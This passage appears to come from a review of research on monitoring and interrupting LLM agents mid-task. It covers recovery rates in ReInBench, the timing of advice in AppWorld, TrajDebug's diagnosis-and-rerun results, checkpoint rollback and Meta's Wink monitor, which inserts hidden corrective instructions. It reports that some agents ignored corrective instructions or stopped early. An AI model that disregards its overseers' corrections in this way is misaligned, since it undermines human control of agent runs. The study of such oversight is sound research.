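Interrupting is also wasteful if the agent was about to fix the problem. In ReInBench, the dataset that Duan and colleagues built from 1,259 recorded runs, agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors with no outside advice. One agent looking up flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and had reopened the airline's page three steps after that.

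The agent noticed because it could see what happened on the page, and all the agents in ReInBench had such feedback. The 725 recoveries are therefore closer to evidence for environment signals than for self-review, although the study did not test the same agents without those signals.

Recovery rates differed widely between agents. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9%. On web tasks, a GPT-5 agent did all the runs and resolved 32.8% of its errors. The gap between the two Claude models was about as large on the tasks where all three desktop agents had made errors, so easier tasks don't explain it.

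When desktop agents recovered from errors, half of the recoveries took two steps or fewer, though the slowest took 78. These agents resolved 54.8% of their errors overall, so an error that remains after two steps has at most about a 38% chance of being resolved without help. Waiting briefly before interrupting would avoid many unnecessary interruptions, but it would be a poor policy before an action that the agent can't undo, such as a payment.

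Duan and colleagues did not send the agents any advice, so their data can't show whether interrupting would have worked better than waiting. Ji and colleagues made that comparison at 200 points where Sentry had detected a problem, continuing the run twice from the same state, once with guidance and once without. A small Qwen model got past the immediate problem 33.5% of the time without guidance and 60.5% with it. Sentry's own verifier judged these recoveries, and people agreed with its judgements in 81.8% of the cases they checked. The final score, which doesn't depend on that verifier, was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

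### The best moment and the faulty step

In Li and colleagues' AppWorld data, the best time to interrupt an agent was often before it went wrong. In runs that a message could rescue, messages helped most in the middle of the run, while the first step that a judge marked as wrong came in the last third. Messages sent after a step judged wrong also helped less than those sent after a step judged correct.

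One reason is that a message arrived only after the agent had carried out the step. Suppose an agent has to pay back everyone who contributed to a dinner. It reads the first page of the list of contributors at step 12 and sends the payments at step 20. If a judge marks step 20 as the error, a message there arrives after the money has gone out. A message at step 12 could prompt the agent to check for a second page, although reading the first page was not a mistake.

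The agent's uncertainty is also a weak guide to when to interrupt it. The best of the 14 uncertainty measures was the probability the model assigned, when asked, to its step being correct. When the agent received guidance from past failures, this measure's ranking of the steps typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by actual benefit. It was among the worst measures at telling failing runs from successful ones, so a monitor can't rely on one measure to decide both which runs need help and when to interrupt. On finished AppWorld runs, Gemma scored 69.0% without help. Its score was 69.3% with a monitor that learned only which runs failed, 71.6% with one that learned which steps were wrong, and 73.4% with one that learned from the measured effects of messages.

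### Starting again with advice about the error

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite, because its agents did better when a diagnosis started from the right step. It defines the critical error as the earliest step where a correct action, followed by correct later steps, would have turned the failure into a success. In one run, an airline customer wanted to change a booking for at most $200. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline's rules require the same class for the whole booking. The agent then spent most of its remaining steps on failed payments before passing the customer to a person. The payment failures were real errors, but they followed from the impossible offer.

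TrajDebug has a model look for contradictions with the task, with earlier observations or within a single step, and quote both sides of each one. It then sets aside errors that the agent repaired or that did not affect the outcome, and picks the remaining error that best explains the failure. Such errors are common. In 50 failed runs, annotators found 331 errors that were not critical, and the agents had repaired 61.9% of them. Averaged over seven datasets, TrajDebug identified the exact step in 34.1% of failed runs, compared with 25.7% when the same model read the run and answered directly.

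Qi and colleagues then turned each diagnosis into advice, added it to the agent's instructions and reran the failed task from the beginning. The agent was GLM-5.1, and the tasks were customer service for an airline and a shop, plus 100 software repairs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Advice for the second attempt | Airline | Shop | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
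| First attempt, no advice | 78.0 | 84.2 | 72.0 | 78.07 |
| Reflection on the failed run | 84.0 | 93.9 | 78.0 | 85.3 |
| Direct request for the critical step | 88.0 | 93.9 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| TrajDebug | 90.0 | 95.6 | 81.0 | 88.87 |

Most of the rise from 78.07% to 88.87% does not depend on how well TrajDebug locates the error. The percentages imply 57 failed first attempts. The second attempt succeeded on 28 of these tasks with TrajDebug's advice, 24 with the direct request and 20 with plain reflection. In a stricter comparison, the same model wrote the advice in the same format and only the chosen step differed. Advice based on TrajDebug's steps led to 23 successes, compared with 17 for the directly requested steps. Qi and colleagues did not test a second attempt without advice, so it is unclear how many of these tasks would have succeeded without it. They also reran only failed tasks, so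 the results do not show whether the advice would cause otherwise successful runs to fail.

Restarting probably explains much of the conflict with Li and colleagues' result. In a fresh run, the agent receives the advice before it makes the mistake, so there is no damage to undo. The airline agent can read at the start that a booking needs a single class and never make the offer. The error's location determines the content of the advice in both cases, but in the middle of a run it also determines when the agent receives it.

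Restarting can't be the whole explanation, however. Li and colleagues also tested messages at every point before the faulty step, and the best moments were still well ahead of the error. Their advisers had only the steps so far to work from, whereas TrajDebug read the complete failed run before writing its advice. Without the full run, an adviser may do better to intervene earlier, while the agent still has several good options. Giving identical advice at the start of a new run, just before the error and just after it would separate the effect of restarting from that of hindsight, but neither study did this.

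Some systems combine the two approaches by returning to an earlier point with a memory of what failed. In *AgentRewind* (2026), the agent can choose a checkpoint and write itself a note about ideas it has ruled out. The harness then restores the conversation and the environment to that point. This keeps the good early work and removes the damage, as long as the harness controls everything the agent has changed. It can't take back an email, for example. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that the system also has to decide which information to keep. For instance, if the agent created a customer record after the checkpoint, a note with the record's number will refer to a record that no longer exists.

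### Course correction at Meta

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a system that interrupts coding agents used by thousands of developers at Meta. At regular intervals, a separate model reads the run and looks for loops, repeated tool errors and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds one, it adds corrective instructions, hidden from the user, to the agent's conversation. In one case, a developer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code instead of calling the tool. Wink added an instruction to call it, and the agent did. The instruction contained no new facts, because the developer's request was already in the conversation.

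About 29% of a sample of more than 42,000 runs had at least one such problem. Newer models still had these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got stuck in loops more often (3.6% of runs compared with 2.2%).

An LLM judge counted the agent as recovered only if the next 15 steps showed progress and the same problem did not return.

| Runs | Number | Recovered |
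|---|---|---|
| One intervention | 5,194 | 90.93% |
| Several interventions | 5,360 | 79.07% |

These figures measure local recovery, not whether the code was correct. They also overstate what Wink achieved, because they include agents that would have recovered without it. Runs with only one intervention are partly selected for success, since a problem that continued would probably have triggered another message. In a manual check of some of the judge's verdicts, 85.71% of the claimed recoveries were real.

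A controlled test, in which Nanda and colleagues switched Wink on for half of the traffic for 15 days, gives a better idea of the benefit. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These averages include the many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the effect on troubled runs was larger. Even so, the improvement was much smaller than one would expect from the recovery rates. When Ji and colleagues tested a version of Wink with a small Qwen model, it raised scores on WebShop and AppWorld but lowered them slightly on two other benchmarks.

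Four members of Nanda and colleagues' team read a sample of the runs that had not recovered. The agent had ignored the instructions in 37% of these runs, ended too early in 22%, and run into faults in the tools or the editor in 19%. If the sample is typical, agents ignored the instructions in about 6% of all runs with interventions. The position of the message may matter here, as Woo and colleagues found for advice about tool errors, but Nanda and colleagues did not report testing other positions.

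Sometimes the guidance arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem. Wink runs in parallel so the agent never has to wait for it, but the agent can take several more steps before a message is ready. In one test Wink checked the run only every five steps, while half of the desktop recoveries in ReInBench took two steps or fewer. A harness could check whether the problem still exists before delivering the message.
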